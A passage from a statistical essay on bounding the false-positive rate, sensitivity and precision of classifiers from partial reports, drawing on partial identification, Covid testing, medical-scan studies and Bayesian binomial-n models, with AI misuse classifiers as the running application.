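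They also looked at a study that predicted premature births with a reported accuracy of 94.47%, from data with 38 positive and 262 negative records. Its researchers had split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, but none of the 918 possible splits could have produced the reported scores. The scores were possible with 244 positives, the number the study had after generating artificial ones, which suggests that the researchers had also tested on the artificial cases.

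Errors of this kind are common. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 2,456 results from 49 papers on software that predicts which parts of a program contain defects. They found that 262 results (10.7%) were inconsistent, and another 715 (29.1%) came with too little information to check. Some of the inconsistencies may be typing errors. Taylor, Mahtani and Aronson (2021), in *Extracting data from diagnostic test accuracy studies for meta-analysis*, note that results may also be inconsistent because some participants did not complete a study, so different rates cover different people.

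The same check works on the test with 100 harmful prompts. If its developer also reported 1,000 harmless prompts and an accuracy of 95%, the figures would be inconsistent, because 20 mistakes in 1,100 prompts give an accuracy of 98.2%.

### Estimates from an AUC

Some papers report only the AUC (also called the AUROC), which summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds rather than at the one in use. Khatami, Faghihi and colleagues (2025), in *Calculation of Sensitivity and Specificity from Partial Data for Meta-Analyses*, tried to recover sensitivity and specificity from the AUC and the prevalence. They used the binormal model, which assumes that the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width for positive and negative cases. The AUC then determines how far apart the curves are, but the analyst still has to guess the threshold. The method picks the one that makes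 the fewest errors overall.

Khatami and colleagues compared the results with the reported figures for 183 models that predict death after a heart attack. On average, the specificity estimates were off by 21 percentage points and the sensitivity estimates by 58. Guessing 50% every time would have been more accurate for sensitivity, because that guess is never off by more than 50 points.

The estimates were worst where deaths were rare, partly because the binormal method assumes the threshold that gives the fewest errors. When positive cases are rare, that threshold flags almost nothing, and no one would set a safety classifier that way. For example, Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector of hijacked agents. With attacks at 2% of sessions, the method estimates that the detector has a sensitivity of 6% and a precision of 64%, but they measured a precision of 7.6%.

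An AUC gives a lower bound on the FPR at a given sensitivity, even without assuming bell curves. Sensitivity never falls as the FPR rises, so the area under the curve is at least sensitivity × (1 − FPR), and the FPR is therefore at least 1 − AUC/sensitivity. If that detector runs at a sensitivity of 90%, its FPR can't be below 2.3%. If a paper prints the whole curve, a reader can measure points off the graph, which Khatami and colleagues found much more dependable.

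### Ranges for the usual partial reports

Even when the figures don't determine the table, they rule out many tables. Each heading below is followed by the range of FPRs consistent with the figures (the identified set) and the result for the million-exchange example, where the true FPR is 0.0410%.

| Reported figures | Identified set for the FPR | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0 to 1 | 0% to 100% |
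| Sensitivity and precision | sensitivity × odds of harm × (1 − precision)/precision | 4.1 × odds of harm |
| TP, FP and total | FP/(total − TP) to 1 | 0.0410% to 100% |
| Flag rate* | 0 to flag rate | 0% to 0.05% |
| Flag rate and sensitivity | 0 to flag rate | 0% to 0.05% |
| Flag rate and prevalence* | (flag rate − prevalence)/(1 − prevalence), or 0 if that is negative, to flag rate | 0.0400% to 0.0500% |
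| Flag rate, precision and a ceiling on prevalence | flag rate × (1 − precision)/(1 − flag rate × precision) to flag rate × (1 − precision)/(1 − ceiling) | 0.0410% to 0.0414% (ceiling of 1%) |

\* Assuming that the classifier flags harmful items at least as often as harmless ones.

**Sensitivity alone.** The example's 90 true positives and 10 misses are compatible with any number of false positives from 0 to 999,900.

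**Sensitivity and precision.** Precision links the two columns. For every true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives, and the number of true positives is the sensitivity times the number of harmful items. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of harmless items gives the formula in the table, in which the odds of harm are prevalence/(1 − prevalence). The formula describes a curve, with exactly one FPR for each prevalence. At the example's odds of 1 to 9,999, the FPR is 0.041%, and if harm were ten times as common it would be 0.41%.

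The precision and the prevalence must come from the same set of items. Suppose the developer in the earlier example used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, which makes the FPR 13%. An analyst who combined the 88% precision from that test with a prevalence of one in 10,000 would get an FPR of about 0.0013%, which is too low by a factor of 10,000.

**TP, FP and the total.** A developer that reviews every flagged item and nothing else knows these three numbers but not how many unflagged items are harmful. If none are, the number of harmless items is the total minus TP, and the FPR is at its lowest. If all are, the false positives are the only harmless items, and the FPR is 100%. In the example, that would require 999,500 unnoticed harmful exchanges in a million, which is so implausible that the upper limit is of no practical use.

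**Flag rate and sensitivity.** The hypothetical report gives a sensitivity of 90% and a flag rate of 0.05%. The harmful items that the classifier catches can't outnumber its flags, so prevalence is at most 0.05%/0.9, or 556 per million. At that prevalence, every flag is correct and the FPR is zero. As prevalence falls towards zero, the FPR rises towards 0.05% and precision falls towards zero. The report therefore limits the FPR to less than 0.05% but doesn't narrow the range of possible precision.

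An estimate of prevalence narrows that range considerably. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) derive limits on the FPR from a sample of known positives, a set of unlabelled items and the share of those items that are positive. They put a confidence interval around the sensitivity and find the highest and lowest FPR it allows. If the example's prevalence is known to be 0.01% and its sensitivity is between 80% and 95%, the FPR is between 0.0405% and 0.0420%. Their method requires the known positives to be a random sample of all positives, which a set of red-team attacks is not.

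### Why the flag rate caps the false-positive rate

The flag rate is probably the most useful single figure for a reader who wants the FPR. Flagged items are either true or false positives, so dividing both by the total gives:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

The flag rate is an average of sensitivity and FPR, weighted by prevalence and one minus prevalence, so it lies between them. If the classifier flags harmful items at at least as high a rate as harmless ones, the FPR can't exceed the flag rate. In the example, the flag rate of 0.05% is the sum of 0.009% from harmful exchanges and 0.041% from harmless ones.

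The condition is mild. Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010) require a slightly stricter version throughout *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, arguing that a test which fails it contains no useful information. A safety classifier could conceivably fail it on real traffic if the only people still attempting misuse were experts at evasion. Even then, the FPR could be no higher than the flag rate divided by (1 − prevalence), which is its value when every flagged item is harmless. With 1% of traffic harmful, the cap in the example would rise only from 0.05% to 0.0505%.

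Britain's Office for National Statistics used this argument during the Covid pandemic, when sceptics claimed that most positive tests were false. According to Antivirus' *Claim 91 of Covid cases are false positives*, the Office pointed out that only 159 of 208,730 samples in its survey had tested positive over six weeks. Even if all 159 were false positives, the FPR would have been about 0.08%, a limit the Office could calculate without knowing how many people were infected.

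For the same reason, the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured is an upper bound on the FPR for that month's traffic as a whole. The FPR for a single group, such as chemists, can exceed it, because that group's flag rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share of traffic.

#### Adding precision to the flag rate

A flag rate of 0.05% with a precision of 18% means that false positives make up 0.041% of all traffic. The FPR is that figure divided by the harmless share of traffic, which is close to 1 when harm is rare. If at most 1% of traffic is harmful, the FPR is between 0.0410% and 0.0414%. Even if half of the unflagged exchanges were harmful, the FPR would only double, to 0.082%.

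The same two figures barely constrain sensitivity, which is the true-positive share of traffic (0.009%) divided by the prevalence.

| Prevalence | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009% | 0.0410% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.0410% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.0410% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.0414% | 0.9% |

A developer that reviews its flags can therefore state its classifier's FPR on real traffic with some confidence and still have almost no idea how much misuse the classifier misses.

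#### A second opinion in place of a reference standard

Kunz and colleagues showed how to tighten the cap without knowing which items are harmful. Two raters judge the same items independently, and their agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both raters have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the FPR is at most flag rate × (1 − kappa), and the sensitivity is at least flag rate + kappa × (1 − flag rate).

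Two classifiers with the error rates in the million-exchange example would have a kappa of about 0.16. The FPR would then be at most 0.0419%, close to the true value, while the sensitivity could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. This calculation assumes that the classifiers make errors independently, which is unlikely for AI classifiers. Two models trained on similar data will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would make both look better than they are. A deterministic classifier that judges every item twice agrees with itself perfectly, so the formula would put its FPR at zero.

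### What each assumption buys

Several of these ranges depend on an assumption, such as a ceiling on prevalence. In economics, Manski has promoted first finding what the data imply under the weakest assumptions, then explicitly adding stronger ones. *Recent Developments in Partial Identification* contrasts this with the usual practice, in which researchers seek an exact value and adopt whatever assumptions they need to get it.

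The next table does this for someone who knows only that a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic. Each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Added assumption | FPR | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| At most 1% of exchanges are harmful | 0% to 0.0505% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| The classifier flags harmful exchanges at least as often as harmless ones | 0% to 0.05% | 0.05% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
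| At most 0.02% of exchanges are harmful | 0.030% to 0.050% | 0.05% to 100% | 0% to 40% |
| Exactly 0.01% of exchanges are harmful | 0.040% to 0.050% | 0.05% to 100% | 0.01% to 20% |
| The classifier flags at least half of the harmful exchanges | 0.040% to 0.045% | 50% to 100% | 10% to 20% |

The first assumption accounts for nearly all of the narrowing in the bounds on the FPR, and few people would dispute it for a general-purpose chatbot. The bounds on precision don't change until the analyst makes a specific assumption about how common misuse is. The bounds on sensitivity barely change until the last row, where the analyst assumes half of the answer.

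A reader who doubts an assumption can go back up the table to the last row they accept, which they couldn't do if given only a point estimate, such as an FPR of 0.042%.

Many researchers dislike reporting ranges, partly, Manski argues, because scientific journals reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. He calls the resulting unwarranted certainty "incredible certitude". One form of this is "wishful extrapolation", the use of untenable assumptions to extend a result beyond the data. Applying a sensitivity measured on red-team attacks to real misuse would be an example, unless the analyst had evidence that the two are alike.

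The ranges can be too wide to support a conclusion, as in the sensitivity column above. But even a wide range can be enough to make a particular decision. For example, a company that wants to know whether a filter will annoy its typical customer needs only the third row, which shows that the filter blocks at most one harmless exchange in 2,000.

### A precedent from the Covid pandemic

In the spring of 2020, health authorities had tested only a small part of the population, mostly people with symptoms, using tests of uncertain accuracy. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2021) shows how to bound the infection rate from such data. Reviewers who read only a small, suspicious part of a company's traffic face much the same problem.

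Stoye assumes that a positive result is always correct. Without further assumptions, prevalence is then at least the share of the population that tested positive and at most 100%. To narrow this range, Stoye first assumes that the test's sensitivity is between 70% and 95%, which limits how many of the people tested could be infected. Stoye then assumes that the odds of being tested are at least as high for infected people as for uninfected people.

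The second step matters much more, because most people had not been tested and the first step doesn't limit how many of them were infected. If infected people are at least as likely to get a test as uninfected people, prevalence in the whole population can't be higher than among those tested. For Italy on 24 April 2020, this lowered the upper limit to 16.9%. Assuming infected people had at least twice the odds of getting a test lowered it to 9.4%, and five times the odds lowered it to 5.1%. The lower limit stayed at 0.3% throughout.

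Even under the weakest of these assumptions, at most 16.9% of Italians had been infected, so the recorded deaths implied a fatality rate of at least 0.26%, well above the roughly 0.1% of seasonal flu. Stoye's limits used data already available and contradicted the suggestion by some commentators at the time that Covid was no deadlier than flu.

Earlier work by Manski and Molinari had instead assumed a negative predictive value (NPV) between 60% and 90%. For the first day of data from Illinois, this gave an upper limit of 46% on the infection rate, compared with Stoye's 13%. Stoye objects that an NPV of at most 90% means that at least 10% of people who test negative are infected, so no data could bring the lower limit to zero. For Illinois, the assumption also implied a test sensitivity between 20% and 50%, which was hard to reconcile with the medical literature. The same problem arises with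 safety classifiers. An NPV of at most 99.9% means that at least one in 1,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful, which is 100 times the rate in the million-exchange example.

Stoye's formulas apply directly here. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the million exchanges, including all 500 flagged ones, and correctly identify 90 as harmful and the rest as harmless. With no assumption about the other 990,000, prevalence is between 0.009% and just over 99%. If harmful exchanges were at least as likely as harmless ones to be reviewed, prevalence is at most 0.9%. If their odds of review were at least five times as high, it is at most 0.19%, which is still far above the true prevalence of 0.01%. Even under this stronger assumption, the classifier's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

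### Adding sampling error to a range

All the ranges so far treat the reported figures as exact. To allow for sampling error, an analyst has to widen each range a little at both ends, which makes it a confidence interval.

How much to widen the range for sampling error depends on what the interval should contain. The interval can be made wide enough to contain the whole identified set with 95% confidence. Imbens and Manski proposed a method in 2004 that aims only to contain the true value, which is usually what people want and allows a shorter interval. If the range is wide compared with the sampling error, the true value can't be close to both ends, so sampling error can exclude it at only one of them. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is then enough, instead of the usual 1.96. If the range is very short, sampling error at either end can exclude the true value, so the multiplier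 has to rise back towards 1.96. Stoye refined the method in 2009.

In the million-exchange example, the flag rate of 0.05% has a standard error of about 0.0022 percentage points if the exchanges are independent. An assumed prevalence of 0.01% gave an FPR range of 0.0400% to 0.0500%. Extending that range by 1.645 standard errors each way gives 0.0363% to 0.0537%. With 100 times as much traffic, the interval would shrink to 0.0396% to 0.0504%, and with unlimited traffic it would shrink only to the original range.

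Either of the two kinds of uncertainty can matter more, depending on the case. Stoye's Covid samples were so large that sampling error changed the limits by no more than the rounding in the tables. Kunz and colleagues used a smaller study to estimate tooth decay among Belgian six-year-olds. Examiners found decay in 11.8% of 3,378 children, but the researchers had to estimate the agreement between examiners from only 120 children. Their range for the true prevalence was 7.2% to 18.8%, and allowing for sampling error widened it to between 5.7% and 21.9%. An ordinary 95% interval around the 11.8%, using their standard error of 0.6 points, would have run only from about 10.6% to 13.0%.

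## Bayesian models that fill in an incomplete table

When a report gives only the true positives, the false positives and the total, algebra puts a lower limit on the false-positive rate but no useful upper limit. Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic try to narrow this range with models that assign a probability to every table that fits the reported counts. The models give a best estimate for each missing cell and an interval around it. They were developed for medical tests, where ill patients correspond to harmful items and healthy patients to harmless ones.

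### Two kinds of incomplete report

Two published studies motivated the models. *Comparison of computer-assisted brush biopsy results with follow up scalpel biopsy* (2002) concerns a test for early signs of mouth cancer. Of 243 patients with an abnormal brush result, 93 had cancer or dysplasia (abnormal cells that can become cancer) and 150 had neither, a precision of 38%. The study covers only patients with abnormal results, so it gives only the flagged row of the table. An AI company that reviews its flags and publishes only how many were right and wrong also gives only that row.

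The total is also available for the second study. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, ran commercial AI software on 620 head scans to look for bleeding inside the skull. The software flagged 122 scans, 105 of them correctly. A reader of the paper has to divide the 498 unflagged scans between misses and true negatives.

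Wismüller and Stockmaster also report a sensitivity of 95.0%, a specificity of 96.7% and an accuracy of 96.4%, although Antonijevic and colleagues treat the rest of this second table as missing. With 105 true positives, that sensitivity implies five or six misses. Five would give 95.5% and six would give 94.6%, so at least one printed figure is slightly off. These figures are enough to nearly complete the table by algebra, so the table is a useful second test for the Bayesian models.

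### Estimating a denominator from one count

Suppose there are H harmful items, and the classifier flags each one independently with probability s, its sensitivity. The number of true positives then follows a binomial distribution:

P(TP given H and s) = C(H, TP) × s^TP × (1 − s)^(H − TP)

C(H, TP) is the number of ways to choose which of the H items the classifier flags. In the textbook version of this problem, H is known and only s is estimated, but here both are unknown. The false positives follow the same formula, with the harmless total replacing H and the FPR replacing s.

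Statisticians call this the binomial-n problem, and Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane were working on it in the early 1940s. A count of 71 true positives could be 96% of 74 harmful items or 9.6% of 740. If every sensitivity is equally likely beforehand, averaging the formula over s gives exactly 1/(H + 1) for any H of at least 71. The count is therefore only about ten times as likely with 74 harmful items as with 740, and it rules out no total above 70.

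In 1971, Draper and Guttman published a Bayesian method for estimating how many appliances of a certain type there were in an area from the number that came in for repair each week. Their prior made every total equally likely up to a fixed ceiling, and gave the repair probability a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Kahn later pointed out that the answer depends crucially on the ceiling (reported in Raftery, 1987, *Inference for the Binomial N parameter*).

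Raftery used a prior with no upper limit, in which the probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N. Given a single count x, the posterior probability of N is x/(N(N + 1)), and its median is 2x − 1. Harold Jeffreys had reached the same solution to the problem of estimating how many bus lines a town has from the number on one bus.

For 71 true positives, this prior gives a posterior median of 141 harmful items, with a 95% interval from 72 to 2,839 and an infinite mean. Under the same prior, a single count provides no information about the sensitivity, whose posterior is identical to its prior whatever the count. This is because C(N, x)/N equals C(N − 1, x − 1)/x, and multiplying these terms by the probabilities and summing over N gives the same total for every value of s.

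#### Why repeated counts help so slowly

With several counts from the same population, an analyst can also use how much they vary. The variance of a binomial count divided by its mean is one minus the rate, so the counts barely change between periods if the classifier catches nearly everything. If it catches very little, the variance is close to the mean for any total, and the analyst can estimate only the product of the total and the rate, not each separately.

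DasGupta and Rubin (2004), in *Estimation of Binomial Parameters when Both n, p are Unknown*, proved that no unbiased estimator of the total exists. They also showed that the most obvious estimator, the largest count seen, can be far too low. When the total is 100 and the rate is 30%, it takes 31,500 counts to have an even chance that the largest one reaches 50.

Bayesian estimates do better, but they still need a lot of data when the rate is low. Schneider, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2018) proved in *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem* that the posterior converges to the true total if the number of counts grows slightly faster than the total's sixth power. Their simulations suggest that roughly the fourth power may be enough.

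A safety classifier's false positives are a very hard case. At the million-exchange example's FPR of 0.041%, the ratio of variance to mean is 0.99959. An analyst would need about twelve million separate counts for the sampling error in that ratio to be as small as its distance from 1. If a developer publishes its traffic volume, that figure is a good estimate of the harmless total, because nearly all traffic is harmless, but the harmful total remains unknown.

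*Revisiting Estimation of Number of Trials in Binomial Distribution* (Georgieva and Vidakovic, 2025) surveys work on the binomial-n problem, which is to estimate the number of trials in a binomial distribution. The models for incomplete tables estimate this number separately for each column, from a single count.

### The priors that take the place of the missing data

When the total N is available, the harmful total H and the harmless total must add up to it, so the harmless total is N − H. The model's three unknowns are then H, the sensitivity and the FPR. Its likelihood is the binomial probability of the true positives times that of the false positives.

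Antonijevic and colleagues give both rates beta priors. A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b) and has the same effect as having already seen a flagged items and b unflagged ones. If H were known, the posterior for the sensitivity would be Beta(a + TP, b + H − TP). The posterior for the FPR would have the same form, using the counts in the other column.

They offer three priors for H. The first makes all feasible values equally likely. The second is a Poisson distribution, cut off so that H stays below N, with an unknown mean that has a gamma prior. A Poisson distribution with a given mean is fairly narrow (for a mean of 100, most values lie between 80 and 120), so this prior mildly favours totals near that mean. The third is a negative binomial distribution, which has a second unknown parameter and allows a much wider spread. They recommend this more flexible prior when prevalence is uncertain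 or one column is far larger than the other, as in misuse monitoring.

The program WinBUGS then draws many values for the unknowns, in proportion to their posterior probability. Each draw of H completes the table, with H − TP misses and N − H − FP true negatives. The average of the draws is the estimate, and the middle 95% of them form the credible interval.

*Bayesian reconstruction of contingency tables with partially categorized data* (Gibbons and Greenberg, 1994) reconstructs 2×2 tables from samples in which some cases have both labels and others have only one. In its example, the estimates were not extremely sensitive to the weight of the prior. But those samples included fully classified cases, whereas a report that gives only TP, FP and N contains no labelled cases from the unflagged row.

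Another approach is to list the possible tables without weighting them. *Bayes Lines Tool (BLT)* (2021) describes a program that takes the number of Covid tests and the number of positive results, tries sensitivities and specificities in steps of half a percentage point, and keeps every table that fits. It produced 809,830 tables from 269 daily Dutch reports, with a median precision of around 50%. Restricting sensitivity to at least 90%, specificity to between 95% and 99.5%, and prevalence to at most 20% left 40,200 tables and raised the median precision for autumn and winter to 80–90%.

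The unfiltered calculation takes a median over the list of possible tables, which gives every table the same weight. This amounts to a prior, although the paper presents the calculation as free of prior assumptions. The list is useful by itself as an identified set, but the 50% is an average over a grid that somebody chose.

### A complete breast-scan table with cells hidden

Antonijevic and colleagues tested their models by hiding parts of a complete table. The data come from 182 women with suspicious breast lesions, who all had an MRI scan and then a biopsy, which served as the reference standard.

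| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI positive | 71 | 28 | 99 |
| MRI negative | 3 | 80 | 83 |
| Total | 74 | 108 | 182 |

The scan's true sensitivity is 95.9%, and its true FPR is 25.9%. The researchers gave their models the 71 and the 28, first without the total of 182 and then with it. Every version they tested uses a negative binomial prior for the missing totals. The next table shows their posterior means, with 95% intervals in brackets.

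| Model | Malignant (truth 74) | Benign (truth 108) | FPR (truth 0.259) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged row only | 76.6 (71 to 99) | 106 (40 to 295) | 0.336 |
| Separate columns, each capped at 182 | 76.3 (71 to 97) | 80.4 (38 to 162) | 0.388 |
| Joint model, columns add up to 182 | 73.0 (71 to 93) | 109.0 (89 to 111) | 0.089 |

#### The flagged row alone

In the first row, the model estimated 6 misses and 78 true negatives from the 71 true positives and 28 false positives alone. The true counts were 3 and 80. But the interval for the benign total runs from 40 to 295, so the number of true negatives could be anything from 12 to 267.

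The good estimate of the benign total depends on a well-chosen prior. For the FPR, the researchers used Beta(2, 5), which has a mean of 28.6%, close to the true 25.9%. Dividing the 28 false positives by 0.286 gives 98 benign cases, which is nearly as good an estimate as the model's. The same prior would work very badly for a safety classifier. In the million-exchange example, it would turn the 410 false positives into an estimate of roughly 1,400 harmless exchanges, when the true number is 999,900.

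The count also contributes little to the estimate of 76.6 malignant cases, beyond setting a minimum of 71. The prior for the sensitivity was Beta(2, 1), which favours high values. Combined with a flat prior on the number of malignant cases, it would have given a posterior median of 142, but the researchers reported a median of 74.

The same posterior gives two legitimate estimates of the FPR. The estimated benign total of 106 implies a rate of 26%, but the posterior mean of the FPR is 34%. The two estimates differ because the benign total has a long upper tail, which raises its average a lot but has little effect on the average rate.

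#### Adding a true fact makes the estimate worse

When the researchers added the total of 182, their estimate of the number of benign cases moved from 106 to 80, further from the truth. More information improves estimates on average if the model and its priors are sound, but here the first estimate was close partly by luck. The median was only 86, and a few very large totals had pulled the mean up to 106. The cap of 182 removed those totals, so the mean fell.

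This version also uses the total rather weakly. It caps each column at 182 without requiring the two to add up to 182, and the estimates of 76 and 80 leave about 25 women unaccounted for. The interval for the benign total extends to 162, which is impossible because 71 of the 182 women are known to have malignant lesions, leaving at most 111 with benign ones.

Antonijevic and colleagues acknowledge that the cap made this estimate less accurate. They prefer the joint model, which makes the columns add up, and call it the most balanced of their reconstructions. It estimates 73 malignant and 109 benign cases, each within one patient of the true count.

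Being off by one patient is less impressive than it sounds, because 71 of the malignant cases were given and the joint model only had to estimate how many the scan missed. It estimated 2, and there were 3. Assuming that the scan missed nobody would have given 71 and 111, which is off by three patients in each column. The joint model improves on that assumption, but not by much, and its median for the malignant total is exactly 71, which means no misses.

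### The joint model's false-positive rate

The joint model's false positive rate can't be right. Antonijevic and colleagues report a posterior mean of 0.089 and a median below 0.001, but the true rate is 28/108, or 0.259. At a rate of 0.001, 111 women with benign lesions would have about 0.1 false positives on average, while the data given to the model had 28.

Calculating the posterior mean of the FPR confirms that the printed row doesn't follow from the printed model. The FPR has a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, so with 28 false positives among B benign cases, its posterior is Beta(28.1, B − 27), which has a mean of 28.1/(B + 1.1). B can't exceed 111, so the mean can't be lower than 0.251. If B were 89, the bottom of its printed interval, the mean would be 0.312. Averaging over the printed distribution of B gives about 0.26, almost exactly the true rate.

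The likely explanation appears when the printed figures are set beside the prior.

| Distribution of the FPR | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Upper 97.5% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed posterior | 0.089 | 0.197 | below 0.001 | 0.782 |
| Prior, Beta(0.1, 1) | 0.091 | 0.198 | just below 0.001 | 0.776 |
| Posterior with 28 false positives among 111 benign cases | 0.251 | 0.041 | 0.249 | 0.334 |

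The printed posterior is almost identical to the prior. The run that produced the table seems not to have used the 28 false positives to estimate the FPR, perhaps because the program lacked the line that connects the two. The paper does not explain the similarity, and it interprets the row as a posterior centred near zero with some remaining uncertainty. Settling the question would require checking the code, which Antonijevic and colleagues have published.

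A posterior that matches its prior is the correct result for a single count under Raftery's prior with an unlimited total. In the joint model, however, the total is fixed at 182 and at least 71 of the women have malignant lesions, so 28 false positives rule out a tiny FPR.

The error probably makes little difference to the estimates of 73 and 109. Under the Beta(0.1, 1) prior, 28 false positives are only about 2% more probable with 89 benign cases than with 111, so they hardly affect how the model divides the women between the columns. But the printed mean FPR would mislead anyone who copied it into a review, because it implies a specificity of 91% when the scan's actual specificity was 74%.

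### How the sensitivity prior removes the misses

In the joint model, the prior for the sensitivity is Beta(1, 0.1). This prior is concentrated near 100%, although its mean of 91% sounds reasonable for a good scan. The probability that the sensitivity exceeds t is (1 − t)^0.1, so 63% of the prior lies above a sensitivity of 99%, and half lies above 99.9%.

Such a prior makes even one miss surprising. Averaging the binomial formula over this prior gives the relative support for each possible number of misses, before applying the prior on H. Zero misses has ten times as much support as one miss, and 26 times as much as three, the true number. With a uniform prior on the sensitivity, zero misses would have only about 4% more support than three.

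The breast scan was very sensitive, so this prior did little harm. But the same reported counts could have come from a much worse scan. If it had missed 30 cancers instead of three, there would have been 101 malignant and 81 benign cases, with a sensitivity of 70% and an FPR of 35%. The report would still have contained 71 true positives, 28 false positives and a total of 182, so the model would still have estimated 73 malignant and 109 benign cases. Its 95% interval for the malignant total, 71 to 93, would have excluded the true value of 101.

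Uniform priors on H and both rates give a very different answer from the same three figures. The posterior means are about 117 malignant cases, 65 benign cases and an FPR of about 0.50. The interval for the malignant total runs from 73 to 153, nearly the whole range that algebra allows (71 to 154). These estimates are much less accurate for the breast scan, but the wide interval better reflects how little information the report contains.

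The head-scan data show a similar contrast. With 105 true positives, 17 false positives and 620 scans, uniform priors give a mean of about 409 scans with bleeding, while the reported sensitivity implies 110 or 111. Using the joint model's two beta priors instead, and keeping the prior on H flat, puts just over half of the posterior probability on exactly 105 scans with bleeding, which again means no misses. This is much closer to the truth because the software was good at finding bleeding, which the three counts alone don't show.

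For a safety classifier, misses are usually the errors that matter most, so a prior that nearly rules them out is a poor default. In the million-exchange example, the Beta(1, 0.1) prior would favor zero misses over the true number, ten, by a factor of about 77. A developer that had tested the classifier on a representative sample of real misuse could defend such a prior, but it could then publish the sensitivity it measured instead.

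### What a single test table can establish

Antonijevic and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They claim only that their models produce plausible tables with a measure of uncertainty, not that they find the one true table. They note that the results depend on the priors and on how much a study reports, particularly when only the flagged row is available, and that reconstruction can't replace good reporting. They also considered modelling all four cells together with a multinomial distribution, but concluded that this would add no information about the missing cells, which seems right because a different formula can't supply the missing labels.

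The breast-scan test shows that the approach can produce sensible totals when the priors suit the test being studied. It can't show how often an analyst would choose suitable priors without seeing the complete table, because the researchers had that table throughout and changed the beta priors between the single-column and joint models. One table also can't show whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, since an interval as wide as 40 to 295 would contain the true total for many different tables.

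Raftery ran a more demanding test on the binomial-n problem. In simulations with totals of up to 100 and between 3 and 22 counts each, the 80% intervals contained the true total 82% of the time, and the 95% intervals 95% of the time. The intervals were often very wide. For one deliberately difficult sample, with five counts and a true total of 75, the 80% interval ran from 28 to 211.

A similar test would be feasible for incomplete tables. Researchers could collect a few hundred complete tables from published studies, fix the priors before looking at them, hide the unflagged row of each, and count how often the intervals contain the hidden values. To be relevant to misuse classifiers, the collection would need many tables in which harmful items are rare and the classifier misses a large share of them. In the breast-scan table, by contrast, 41% of cases were malignant and only three of those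 were missed.

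## How much of a Bayesian answer comes from the prior

From the same three figures for the breast scan, the joint model of Antonijevic and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 71 to 93 malignant cases, while uniform priors gave 73 to 153. The difference comes entirely from the priors. With uniform priors on the two error rates, the posterior has an exact formula, which makes it easy to see how little the counts contribute.

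### An exact posterior for the harmful total

Suppose a report gives TP, FP and the total N, and H is the unknown number of harmful items. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the probability of the reported TP averages 1/(H + 1), as in the binomial-n problem. The N − H harmless items likewise give 1/(N − H + 1) for the reported FP. Multiplying both by the prior for H gives a quantity proportional to the posterior:

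prior probability of H / ((H + 1) × (N − H + 1)), for H from TP to N − FP

The limits exist because at least TP items must be harmful and at least FP must be harmless. TP and FP appear nowhere else, so they give no information beyond those limits.

For the breast scan, H can be any whole number from 71 to 154, so there are 84 possible tables. The next table shows five of them, with their posterior probabilities when the prior for H is also uniform.

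| Malignant cases | Missed | Sensitivity | FPR | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0 | 100% | 25.2% | 1.06% |
| 74 (the truth) | 3 | 95.9% | 25.9% | 1.05% |
| 91 | 20 | 78.0% | 30.8% | 1.01% |
| 120 | 49 | 59.2% | 45.2% | 1.12% |
| 154 | 83 | 46.1% | 100% | 1.90% |

The report rules out 99 of the 183 totals from 0 to 182, but it gives little reason to prefer any of the remaining 84 over the others. The most probable total, 154, is less than twice as probable as the least probable, 91. It also gives the least realistic table, in which the scan flags every woman with a benign lesion and misses 83 cancers.

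Even this weak ranking comes from the priors on the two rates. If the analyst replaces the uniform priors with priors proportional to 1/sensitivity and 1/FPR, the averages become 1/TP and 1/FP whatever H is, and all 84 tables get the same weight. The formula barely changes a stronger prior on H. If the analyst starts out believing that 74 malignant cases are ten times as likely as 120, the formula reduces that ratio only to 9.3.

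Uniform priors can give absurd results on real traffic, even though they sound neutral. In the million-exchange example, with 90 true positives and 410 false positives, they give a 46% probability that more than half of all exchanges are harmful. This happens because a uniform prior gives the FPR only a one in 2,000 chance of being below 0.05%. Under that prior, 410 false positives are far less likely among 999,900 harmless exchanges than among a few thousand.

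### Beliefs that the data can't revise

Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian (recounted in Florens and Simoni, 2021, *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*). A proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, always gives a well-defined posterior.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. The negative predictive value can be such a quantity in a 2×2 table with an unreviewed bottom row. The probability of any reported TP, FP and N depends only on the flag rate and the precision. So if the analyst's prior for the negative predictive value doesn't depend on those two rates, its posterior will equal its prior, whether there are 182 scans or a billion.

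Poirier also warns that improper priors can produce improper posteriors. This happens when a report omits the harmful total H and the analyst treats every value from TP upwards as equally likely, because the weights 1/(H + 1) then add up to infinity. Putting a ceiling on H makes the posterior proper, but the answer then depends on the ceiling.

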